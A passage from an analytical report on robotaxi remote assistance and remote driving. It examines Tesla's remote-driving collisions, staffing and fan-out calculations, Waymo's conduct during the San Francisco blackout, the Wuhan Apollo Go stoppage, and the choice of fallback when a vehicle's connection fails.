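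The Houston report also shows how loosely companies use the terms. In the description reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395*, Tesla calls the person who was supporting the ADS remotely a remote assistance operator. However, Electrek found that Tesla had entered "Remote" as the driver type, which it had not done in any earlier report.

### Why five collisions do not give a rate

UA.News reports Electrek's figures second-hand, but they match a later check of the federal data. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, went through the reports available in late November and found the same five collisions among 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes. In two of the five, Tesla had not marked a remote driver in the field for it, so only someone who read the descriptions would have found them. Tesla also recorded its ADS as engaged in all five, although a person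 was driving.

Crash reports do not show how often remote interventions end in a collision, because an intervention that goes well does not produce a report. Electrek's statement that every remote intervention to appear in a crash report ended in a collision is therefore true by definition. Five collisions would be a rate of one in 100 if there were 500 takeovers, and one in 10,000 if there were 50,000. Tesla does not disclose the number of takeovers, and the federal data do not include it. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, and the agency does not adjust its crash counts for either.

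The count of collisions may be incomplete as well. Since June 2025, companies have had to report less severe crashes only if the property damage reaches a threshold, so Tesla may not have had to report some low-speed scrapes. The order also covers a crash only if the ADS was in use within 30 seconds of it, and a remote driver could be in control for longer than that.

By Motorhead's figures, three of the collisions happened after Tesla began to remove safety operators in January 2026, and its driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September. That is roughly one remote-driving collision for every 650,000 driverless miles. Such collisions are therefore uncommon in the service as a whole, but this rate doesn't show how risky each takeover is. If Tesla's remote staff took over half as often, the rate would probably fall even if they drove no better.

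Motorhead also found no case of a remote driver being in control among more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. This supports the companies' claim that their staff do not drive the vehicles remotely. It is not evidence that remote driving is dangerous, since companies that never drive remotely cannot have crashes while doing so.

### Waymo's 2 mph tool

Waymo has a much narrower tool, meant for moving a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In its February 2026 letter, Waymo told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

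This situation differs from the one in Houston, although Electrek considers them almost identical. Waymo's tool moves a car forward onto a shoulder, while the Tesla was at the end of a residential road and had to get out. Tesla's remote drivers can also go five times as fast.

Fixed steering angles spare the person from steering continuously, the task that delay harms most. The 2 mph limit makes a collision mild but does not rule one out, since three of Tesla's five collisions happened at 2 mph or less. The tool's safety record is unknown because Waymo has never used it in service. It is meant to reduce the risk to a car that has stopped in a lane of fast traffic, which is in danger until somebody moves it.

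### Can better displays help?

If remote drivers struggle to judge distance, a display that shows distance directly might help. Kuczma and colleagues tested this with 18 people, mostly students. Thirteen of the 18 had little or no experience of controlling machines remotely. The participants drove a full-size electric vehicle around a course in a car park, about 40 metres long and 10 metres wide. The course included a parking space, a tight turn, a chicane and a stop line.

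Each person drove three laps, each with a different display:

- video from three cameras, with the predicted path drawn on it
- a view from above and behind the vehicle, built from lidar measurements of distance
- front video together with a top-down lidar view.

The researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour one of them. They put the operators in the same car park to keep the delay low.

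| Average result | Cameras | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score out of 100 (higher is better) | 64.7 | 51.1 | 77.9 |
| Workload score out of 100 (lower is better) | 42.7 | 48.0 | 34.6 |
| Time per lap | 149 s | 168 s | 144 s |
| Collisions per lap | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Distance from the stop line | 45 cm | 28 cm | 27 cm |

The participants clearly preferred the combined display, and its usability score was significantly higher than either of the others, but the evidence that they drove better with it is weak. They were significantly faster with it than with lidar alone, and their workload was significantly lower, but neither measure differed significantly between the combined display and the cameras. Collisions did not differ significantly between any of the displays. Participants stopped closer to the stop line with the combined display than with the cameras, but the paper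 does not report a significant difference.

Kuczma and colleagues conclude that the combined display maximises safety margins, which is a stronger claim than their collision data support. They also removed about 7% of the data points as outliers so that extreme manoeuvres would not distort the results. This is reasonable in a study of comfort, but extreme manoeuvres may be the most important data for assessing safety.

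With every display, people hit an obstacle at least one and a half times per lap on average, which is more striking than the differences between displays. They were moving at walking pace or slower, over a short-range link, and could practise beforehand for as long as they wanted. Trained staff would probably do better. Still, as in the Tesla collisions, people crashed while driving slowly through tight spaces, without fast traffic or, as far as anyone can tell, a long delay.

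Few other studies have used real vehicles. Kuczma and colleagues list experiments on remote operation, including a 2025 study in which Wolf and colleagues had 45 people drive a one-tenth-scale car. A small model has little momentum, so it may not show how hard it is to stop a real car. In another 2025 study, Tener and Lanir tested an interface in simulation with 14 people. They gave the vehicle commands instead of steering it, which is closer to remote assistance.

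### Remote driving or remote assistance?

The best argument for remote driving is that the ADS cannot always follow the path a remote assistant suggests. If the software won't cross a kerb or cannot find a way out of a dead end, another suggestion may not help. A remote driver may be able to move the car within a minute or two, while a field crew has to get there through traffic. The time saved could matter a great deal when the car is blocking an ambulance, as in the Austin case described earlier.

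*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) makes a broader case, comparing the two methods for a Level 4 truck that travels mostly on highways between depots, with short stretches on ordinary streets. The paper analyzes situations rather than testing them in an experiment, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving.

Hans and Walter find remote driving better where the road is difficult for long distances or changes without warning. If lane markings are missing for several miles, a remote driver can drive that stretch, while a remote assistant would have to resolve one problem after another. At a construction site, a remote driver can take over before the truck arrives. Remote assistance, they say, requires the truck to stop first, which holds up other traffic. They consider remote assistance generally sufficient at toll and weigh stations, where the truck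 is stationary and someone mainly has to interpret what the staff want. They also expect remote assistance to work better on a weak network, since it needs less bandwidth and tolerates more delay.

The claim about stopping is too strong for robotaxis, since Waymo's cars can keep moving while they wait for an answer. Taking over a moving car also brings back the problem of distance, since at 25 mph the car would cover 11 metres every second while the new driver tried to understand the scene. Tesla's staff can take over only a car that has stopped or almost stopped, so its robotaxis lack the main advantage that Hans and Walter see in remote driving.

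Remote driving can also come before full autonomy. A company could start a service with people driving every trip remotely, then let software take over on the easier roads. Hans and Walter propose such a division, with the ADS driving where the network is poor and a person driving where the traffic is confusing. But some places have both problems at once, such as a construction site between tall buildings.

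Brettin and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee a reliable enough connection. They would therefore allow remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition on its own if the link fails. This limit makes remote driving less appealing, because a vehicle most needs a remote driver where its own software cannot handle the situation.

Security is another argument against remote driving. Interiano writes that Aurora's trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor an intruder can drive one from a distance. Tesla requires its staff to log in with a physical security device and encrypts the link. These measures make an attack harder, but an intruder still has more to gain from a car that accepts remote steering commands than from one that accepts only advice.

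One possible compromise is shared control, in which the remote driver steers but the car checks each command and brakes if obeying it would cause a collision. Hans and Walter describe this as remote driving with extra safety measures. In its letter, Tesla mentions no check for obstacles while a person is driving. If its cars have one, it did not prevent the five collisions. Such a check might have stopped the car before the fence or the SUV, though perhaps not before a stump hidden in grass.

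The Houston car was empty and on a dead-end residential road. Unless it was blocking somebody's way, waiting for a field crew would probably have done little more than delay Tesla. A car stopped in a fast lane or in front of an ambulance is a much better reason to drive remotely, provided the driver can see the whole path and keeps to walking pace.

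## How many vehicles can one person support?

On an ordinary day, one remote assistant can support dozens of robotaxis, because each car only occasionally needs help. That number drops sharply when many cars need help at once. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. In December 2025, during a power cut in San Francisco, its cars sent more requests than its assistants could promptly answer, and some cars waited at dark traffic lights for a reply.

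### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate fan-out from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction effort is roughly how long a person has to spend on the robot before leaving it alone again.

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes the operator can help nine other robots, so the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. In remote driving the neglect time is close to zero, so one person can drive only about one vehicle.

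The result is an upper limit because it assumes that each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the last one. Real requests are irregular, so three robots may need help at once, leaving two to wait, while at other times the operator is idle. The formula has no term for waiting. An operator with ten of these robots would have to work every minute to keep up, and could never clear a queue once one had formed.

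Olsen and Goodrich describe other limits. Each interaction takes longer with more robots because the operator has to remember what each one was doing. Robots can also get in each other's way, so adding more to a crowded space achieves nothing. A high neglect time is not always a good sign, because a designer can raise it by making the robot slower.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting to the calculation and applied it to a simulation of one person controlling several drones. A later set of lecture slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*, lists the three kinds of waiting in the model:

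- the time the operator takes to understand a problem, solve it and carry out the solution
- the time a vehicle queues while the operator deals with other vehicles
- the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation.

With these delays included, the predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of what was happening. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%. A calculated fan-out of ten would become about three in the worst case and about six with the highly automated drones.

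*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) reports a more recent experiment, which also found that the usual models are too optimistic. The paper separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. As the gap between the two grows, the real fan-out falls further below the limit, because operators waste attention by checking too early or leave robots stuck by checking too late.

Waymo's cars avoid part of this problem by requesting help themselves, but a car that requests help it doesn't need takes up staff time, just as an anxious operator would.

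### Waymo's staffing on an ordinary day

The formula requires a request rate, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Anyone applying the formula to a real fleet therefore has to assume a rate.

Suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes one minute to answer. That makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 50 assistants busy on average. The fan-out formula gives the same result, since a car that drives without help for 59 minutes and needs help for one has a fan-out of 60, and 3,000 ÷ 60 = 50. With 70 assistants on duty, 20 are free on average, and the team can answer up to 4,200 requests an hour.

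Because Waymo's assistants take requests from a shared pool, this spare capacity should keep waits rare. If requests arrive independently and at random, standard queueing formulas show that fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait for a free assistant. If each assistant instead had a fixed set of cars and was just as busy, about 71 in 100 would have to wait.

Both assumptions could be well off. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time to an answer is a matter of seconds, so one minute may be too long. Also, only some of the 3,000 cars are on the road at once. They cover about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, about 1,600 would be driving at a typical moment, or 23 per assistant. On the other hand, the 70 assistants include the Event Response Team, which has other work, and not every assistant can take every type of request.

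Older estimates put the workload far lower. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites a calculation by Goodall that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle drove itself. Goodall assumed that each vehicle needs five minutes of help every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars in California disengaged in 2018. At that rate, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need help seven or eight times an hour, which one assistant could provide.

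Waymo has 70 people on duty, so its cars almost certainly make requests much more often than that. A disengagement ends automated driving during a test, whereas a car can send a request just to get a second opinion or to have someone check that the cabin is clean. More frequent requests therefore don't mean the cars have become worse at driving. Waymo also told Markey that requests per mile have fallen over time, but gave no figures.

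### When 500 cars need help together

Now suppose a power cut causes 500 of the 3,000 cars to each send a question every five minutes, while the rest carry on as before.

| Per hour | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the 500 cars | 500 | 6,000 |
| Requests from the other 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Total requests | 3,000 | 8,500 |
| Requests 70 assistants can answer | 4,200 | 4,200 |
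| Assistants needed | 50 | 142 |

The backlog grows by 4,300 requests an hour, or about 70 a minute. It cannot grow that fast for long, because a car waiting for an answer does not send another request. If assistants answered requests in order of arrival and no car resolved its problem without help, the wait would level off at about ten minutes. About 360 of the 500 cars would then be waiting for or getting an answer at any moment, as would about 380 of the other 2,500, many of them in cities where the lights still worked.

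The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the 500 cars asked every 18 minutes instead of every five, the 70 assistants could just keep up. If each answer took 20 seconds, the team could handle 12,600 requests an hour and would have no backlog. But an assistant who takes the next request from the pool usually sees an unfamiliar street. If getting oriented added 20 seconds to the one-minute answer, capacity would fall to 3,150 requests an hour, barely enough for an ordinary day.

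Ordinary staffing formulas handle such surges badly because they treat requests as independent. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) models requests that arrive together, using New York taxi mileage and disengagement reports from Cruise. For a fleet of 1,000 cars, even batches of 500 required no more than one operator per car, but a fleet with one operator per car needs as many people as ordinary taxis do. The staffing problem is much worse in a disaster. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* considers a case in which 147,000 vehicles need remote help simultaneously, nearly eight times the number of operators in Goodall's estimate.

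### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's local customers, according to Fortune. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and the emergency management department advised residents to stay home.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go. Unlike in many other situations, it then waits for the answer, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses its passenger service. A slow answer therefore meant a stopped car. The filing also gives the main times:

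| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detected the first dark signals, and its cars crossed them without notable trouble |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo began calling some cars back because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level, and answers slowed down |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended the service and began to park cars or call them back to the depot |
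| Next day | Waymo resumed the service, except in areas that still had no power |

The filing doesn't explain why requests didn't rise until five hours after the first lights failed. The sun had just set and traffic was getting heavier. Either could have made the intersections harder to interpret.

Three days later, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. It blamed the stops on a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. A resident told Fortune that he had counted five Waymo cars crowding the intersection outside his apartment, and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to reach him.

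### How many cars stopped, and for how long?

At a state conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline of the blackout, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, the company disclosed some of the figures in its filing. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point, and the fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

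The 1,593 stops involved 829 cars, an average of almost two stops per car. Later reports often mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) both refer to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo adds that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. Even if all these stops had been at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no two-minute wait. The stops still total at least 53 hours.

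In over 96% of cases, the car eventually continued on its own. People had to retrieve the rest, about 63 cars. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks handled most of these, but first responders moved two cars themselves. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes the 63 as stuck in intersections, but according to the filing, the retrievals included cars that had parked out of the way of traffic.

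The typical length of the stops is not public. San Francisco legislators asked at a hearing on 2 March 2026 how long the cars had obstructed traffic, and Waymo declined to answer. According to SFCTA, at least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars also delayed answers on its telephone line for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times, and one stayed on hold for 53 minutes, The Voice of San Francisco reports. A company that relies on the same operation to support its cars and answer first responders can become hardest to reach when the most cars are in the way.

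### Why did the assistants fall behind?

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure". Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, Koopman said, and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. The filing supports the point about suspending sooner, since 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension. A backlog like the one in the example would build up much faster than that.

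Suspension also works slowly, because cars already on the road still have to cross dark intersections to reach a depot or somewhere to park. At the hearing, Sam Cooper, Waymo's incident response programme manager, said the company had not stopped immediately because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when the power would return also proved too optimistic. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, gave a different account. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes him as saying that Waymo took its cars off the road after he called its chief executive.

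Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who has long studied automated driving, suspects in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue made the shortage worse. He has seen companies with inadequate systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests. Pictures from the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. If an assistant clears the second car in a line to go while the first is still waiting, the second car can't move and may have to send another request, which adds to the queue. A system that treats each car as independent will not identify which one needs to be freed first.

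Smith presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not published the order in which its assistants answered. But the company said at the March hearing that it had since created a kind of triage system for operational problems, which suggests that its earlier approach needed improvement. Software could do some of the triage, and perhaps an AI system could answer the easier questions.

Waymo says its rules were too cautious. It had introduced the confirmation checks when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller power cuts. The number of questions grew with the fleet and the size of the blackout, but the rule stayed the same. This explanation fits the evidence well, since the same cars had been crossing dark signals without much trouble all afternoon. It is also compatible with Koopman's view, because deciding when cars should stop asking for confirmation is part of managing a fleet, and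 power cuts are not rare. The human-factors researcher Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 drone study, told Axios that California loses power all the time.

A fourth explanation is that the cars lost their mobile connection. Several experts suspected this in the first days, and CBS News still reported it as fact in March. Some cars may have lost their connection, but this can't be the main cause if Waymo's account is right, because disconnected cars could not have added to the spike in requests. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service. He blamed regulators for requiring a connection, but Waymo itself made the rule that kept cars waiting at dark signals.

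### What Waymo changed

Waymo's most important change is probably its new ability to mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there can then treat a dark signal as part of a wider failure and cross the intersection. A Waymo product manager quoted in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, says the cars don't even need to contact remote assistance. In the worked example, this would remove most of the 5,500 extra requests an hour, which would be hard to handle by calling in more staff at short notice.

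It also removes a safety check. If assistants were catching the cars' mistakes at dark traffic signals, some of those mistakes will now happen on the road. If assistants nearly always approved what the car planned to do, the check mostly added delay. Waymo must know how often assistants told a car to wait, but it has not published the figure.

An internal alert now warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Waymo also says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, but Cooper could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. Another Waymo manager, Chinmay Jain, said the company analyses demand in detail and can increase the number of assistants to match. That works for predictable demand, such as a busy Friday night, but is less convincing for a surge that overwhelms the team within minutes, unless trained people are already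 on standby.

These changes should help in the next blackout, but marking a region as dark would not show whether a cracked road is safe after an earthquake or which way to go around rubble. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Cummings wants the federal government to make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

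*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Lurie contacted the state about Waymo cars that had made holiday traffic worse on 4 July 2026. This does not show that the blackout changes failed, because heavy traffic is a different problem from a power cut.

### Staffing ratios and workload

Zoox has a more direct way to prevent overload. It monitors how busy its staff are in real time and, if they are stretched, can bring in more people, move work to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available, according to its letter to Markey. Only reducing the number of cars still works when every centre is full but, like a suspension, it does little for cars that are already on the road and need help.

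Fatigue also limits capacity. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, so a team of 70 would have about 62 people working at any moment, not counting lunch breaks. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. Waymo lets tired assistants log out whenever they need to and passes their requests to others. This is sensible on a normal day, but during a surge each logout leaves more requests for the remaining assistants, who may also be getting tired.

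Published ratios of people to vehicles vary widely because they describe different jobs. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates remotely driven trucks and finds that a fleet needs about 0.5 to 0.6 drivers per truck, or roughly one driver for every two trucks. At 0.6, the trucks completed all their tours with almost no queueing. Each driver still handles only one moving truck at a time, so the fleet presumably needs fewer drivers than trucks because some trucks are parked or loading.

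According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, though they have since relaxed this rule. Human Progress presents Waymo's much lower staffing as proof that its cars handle most situations alone. The low staffing is reasonable evidence that people aren't secretly driving the cars, but much weaker evidence on whether 70 people are enough to support them.

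A ratio of one to three would give Waymo 1,000 assistants, about seven times as many as the power cut in the example requires. Most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day, and people who are idle for hours tend to lose concentration. A minimum ratio also doesn't account for how often the cars request help or how long each answer takes. In the example, 70 assistants are 20 more than needed in one hour and 72 too few in the next, although the number of cars stays the same.

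## What should a vehicle do when its connection or its support fails?

A robotaxi that loses its connection can usually still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, so it should drive on carefully or leave the traffic lane before it stops. On 31 March 2026, about 100 robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan stopped in traffic instead, some of them on elevated expressways. Some passengers waited up to two hours, and many of their calls for help went unanswered.

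In the San Francisco blackout, by contrast, the cars could mostly still reach the assistants, but the assistants were too busy to answer quickly. Either way, the car has to manage without human help for an unknown length of time.

### From driving on to stopping in the lane

A vehicle in this position has four main options, listed here by how much of the vehicle must be working, from most to least.

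| Fallback | Sensors and maps | Road space | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on local judgement | A full view all round, accurate positioning and a map stored on board | The normal lane | Enough to finish the trip or reach a depot |
| Slow down | A clear view ahead for at least the stopping distance, and a view of traffic behind | A lane where slow traffic is not a hazard | Enough to reach a stopping place |
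| Pull over | Views to the side and behind, and a map or cameras that can tell a shoulder from a fire station entrance | A free gap longer than the car, close enough to reach | Enough to steer and brake, then to run the lights, doors and phone |
| Stop in the lane | Enough to follow the lane, or nothing at all for the crudest version | Only the space the car already occupies, though other traffic needs a way round | Enough to brake, then to run the lights, doors and phone |

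Brettin and colleagues note that a working ADS can technically keep driving without a link. But it cannot request help, report a crash or connect a passenger to staff, so driving on suits a gap of seconds or minutes better than an outage lasting all evening. They cite Zhang's proposal that the response depend on how long the link has been down. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 330 metres during a 30-second gap in coverage, and stopping for every such gap would cause more trouble than driving through it.

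Slowing down helps most when the car's own sensors are failing, because a car should be able to stop within the distance it can see. Suppose the software takes half a second to react and the car then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. With a clear view of 40 metres, the car can safely travel at up to about 73 km/h. If a dirty or broken sensor cuts that view to 10 metres, its maximum safe speed falls to about 32 km/h. If the car loses its connection, slowing down mainly gives it more time to find somewhere to stop, though a slow car is a hazard on a fast road.

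Pulling over is usually the best way to end a trip, but the car has to find a suitable gap and check for cyclists and traffic before moving over. It can also stop in a bad place. Tandon and colleagues describe how several robotaxis pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

Stopping in the lane needs the least working equipment. The simplest way is to brake in a straight line, which a car can do without sensing its surroundings, although it would leave its lane on a bend. Several of the Brettin paper's researchers had earlier simulated this for a car that loses its connection on an urban road with a human driver behind it. They found a high probability of a rear-end collision, even if the car braked no harder than a person would.

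Keeping a better fallback ready also uses power. For the ADS to take over from a remote driver whose link fails, its sensors and computers have to stay on for the whole drive, and Brettin and colleagues consider the energy this uses significant.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The cars in Wuhan belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At 8:57 p.m., police began to receive reports of cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That was roughly a tenth of the local fleet if it had more than 1,000 cars, the figure in Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, or a quarter if it had about 400, the figure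 in 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026).

The most detailed account comes from a passenger named Lu, who seems to have spoken to two news outlets. His car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, with lorries passing fast on both sides. He said in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* that the system hung up each time he tried to call for help from the rear screen. The app still showed the trip as active. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that after about 30 minutes, an automated voice in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

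At about 10 p.m., after nearly two hours by Lu's account, the car drove itself to the shoulder. Lu still didn't dare get out, and left at about 11 p.m., once the police and an Apollo Go driver had arrived. If these times are right, his car stopped almost an hour before the police received their first report, though the two hours may include part of the journey.

Another passenger, Zhou, told HK01 that her car kept warning of a problem and telling her not to open the door. It drove on for more than ten minutes before stopping, also on an elevated road. A passing traffic officer helped her leave, and she still had to pay the fare. The police pointed out that the doors could be opened, but that was little help to people surrounded by fast traffic.

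Some calls got through, but passengers could not rely on the help line. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached someone who offered a refund and said it was fine to get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger dialled the customer service number more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

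The police reported no injuries, but accounts of collisions conflict. Wang mentions videos of robotaxis that other cars had hit from behind, and 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) refers to several rear-end collisions. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), an agency report based on Bloomberg's, says there were none. Given the videos, there were probably a few minor collisions.

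### "System failure" or a lost connection?

In a preliminary finding, the police gave the cause as a "system failure". This could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the network between them.

Press accounts are more specific but less authoritative. 数智研究社 states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars stopped because they lost contact with the cloud platform, Baidu's central computers. Zhu Xichan, a Tongji University professor giving an opinion from outside the company, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software. The automated message and at least one staff member also gave a network problem as the cause, though staff may not know the cause of an outage while it is happening.

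What happened to Lu's car supports Zhu's view. Wang reports that the car left the carriageway after the in-car SOS system responded, so apparently it could still drive but lacked an instruction or permission. Lu could also phone the police, so the public mobile network was working where he was. These details suggest that a fault in Baidu's servers, or in the cars' connection to them, is more likely than a general mobile outage. But a faulty software update can also stop many cars at once, and no published evidence rules that out.

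An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the findings would be made public. Five months later, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had disclosed neither the cause nor what it had fixed. Officials do not appear to have published any findings.

If a lost connection caused the stoppage, the cars' response was a poor design choice. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) attributes the stoppage to reliance on a central cloud system, through which one fault can stop a whole fleet. The same fault may also have cut passengers off from the staff who could help them, which would make this a common-cause failure of the kind described earlier. A draft Chinese safety standard, finished in June 2026, would require cars to use their own systems to handle a lost connection.

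### How the service came back

Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on 1 April. That month, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, and regulators told cities to review their safety monitoring. The review ended in late June, and by July some cities were gradually issuing permits again, Infobae reports.

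Riders in Wuhan waited longer for service than those in several other cities. *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) found that in late June Apollo Go was running normally in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou, while rows of its cars sat under covers in a Wuhan car park. The app still listed Wuhan as open but never had a car available.

On 3 August, 凤凰网科技 reported that people could again order cars in three Wuhan districts. According to FintecDaily, these are outer areas with simpler traffic. Users completed trips in one district, but in another they waited a long time and no car accepted their orders. On 18 August, the company updated its risk notice to list network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that riders accept when they order. The notice does not make another stoppage less likely.

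### When pulling over does the harm

In Wuhan, pulling over would have been better than stopping in the lane, but it isn't always safe. In the October 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco, the car began to pull over with a woman trapped underneath, before anyone had answered its alert.

Koopman writes that the car's movement after the crash was meant to make the scene safer but caused serious further injury. The connection had not failed, so if the car had waited for a reply, a person could have told it to stay where it was.

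A car needs accurate information about its surroundings to move safely as a fallback, and that information is least reliable after a collision. Cameras and lidar mounted high on a car detect little of what is under it. The safest rule is probably for the car to stay still after any contact that might involve a person until somebody has checked. In the Santa Monica crash described earlier, the Waymo car stopped in its lane, and an assistant later directed it to the kerb. Under this rule, cars would sometimes block a lane after hitting a traffic cone. The rule would not have helped the woman in San Francisco unless it also covered collisions that the software had misclassified.

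### Eleven incidents

Tandon and colleagues make a broader case that stopping is not enough. They list 11 incidents from 2022 to 2026, taken from news reports, city documents and a legislative hearing, and sort them by whether perception, planning or control failed. The paper doesn't explain how they searched or why they picked these cases, and five of the 11 come from the hearing, which the California State Assembly held in April 2024. They call the sample small but say it aims to be representative, though nothing in their method supports that.

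Seven of the 11 cases involve vehicles that stopped or hesitated in a bad place. One was a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine. The other four are mainly about vehicles that moved when they shouldn't have:

- a car that drove at night without headlights
- cars that drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires
- a car that drove away from police officers during a stop
- the Cruise crash.

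According to the paper's text, a sudden stop made the Cruise crash worse, but its own table lists the car as having dragged the pedestrian, which matches Koopman's account. So this case is evidence against moving, not against stopping. The list as a whole still shows that stops can do harm, but not how often they do or whether the alternatives would do less.

Tandon and colleagues propose vehicles that people nearby can direct. Emergency crews make decisions within seconds, but to move a robotaxi they must now contact the company or take over the car manually. The researchers want cars to follow and respond to gestures and spoken instructions from people with authority at the scene. They cite a system that understood traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. However, it was tested in controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and smoke or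 a blocked view could make the results much worse. The car would also have to judge whether the person gesturing has authority to direct it.

Letting someone at the scene instruct a car would be especially useful when the car's link is down, provided it can interpret the instruction on board. With that ability, a stopped car on Wuhan's ring road could have followed a police officer's instruction to move to the shoulder without the officer having to reach anyone at Baidu.

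### Driving remotely only where the car can stop by itself

Brettin and colleagues would allow remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition by itself. In their example, an automated car reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who drives it through. If the link fails halfway and the ADS has to take over, there is little reason to trust it to stop safely, because it was not designed for the site.

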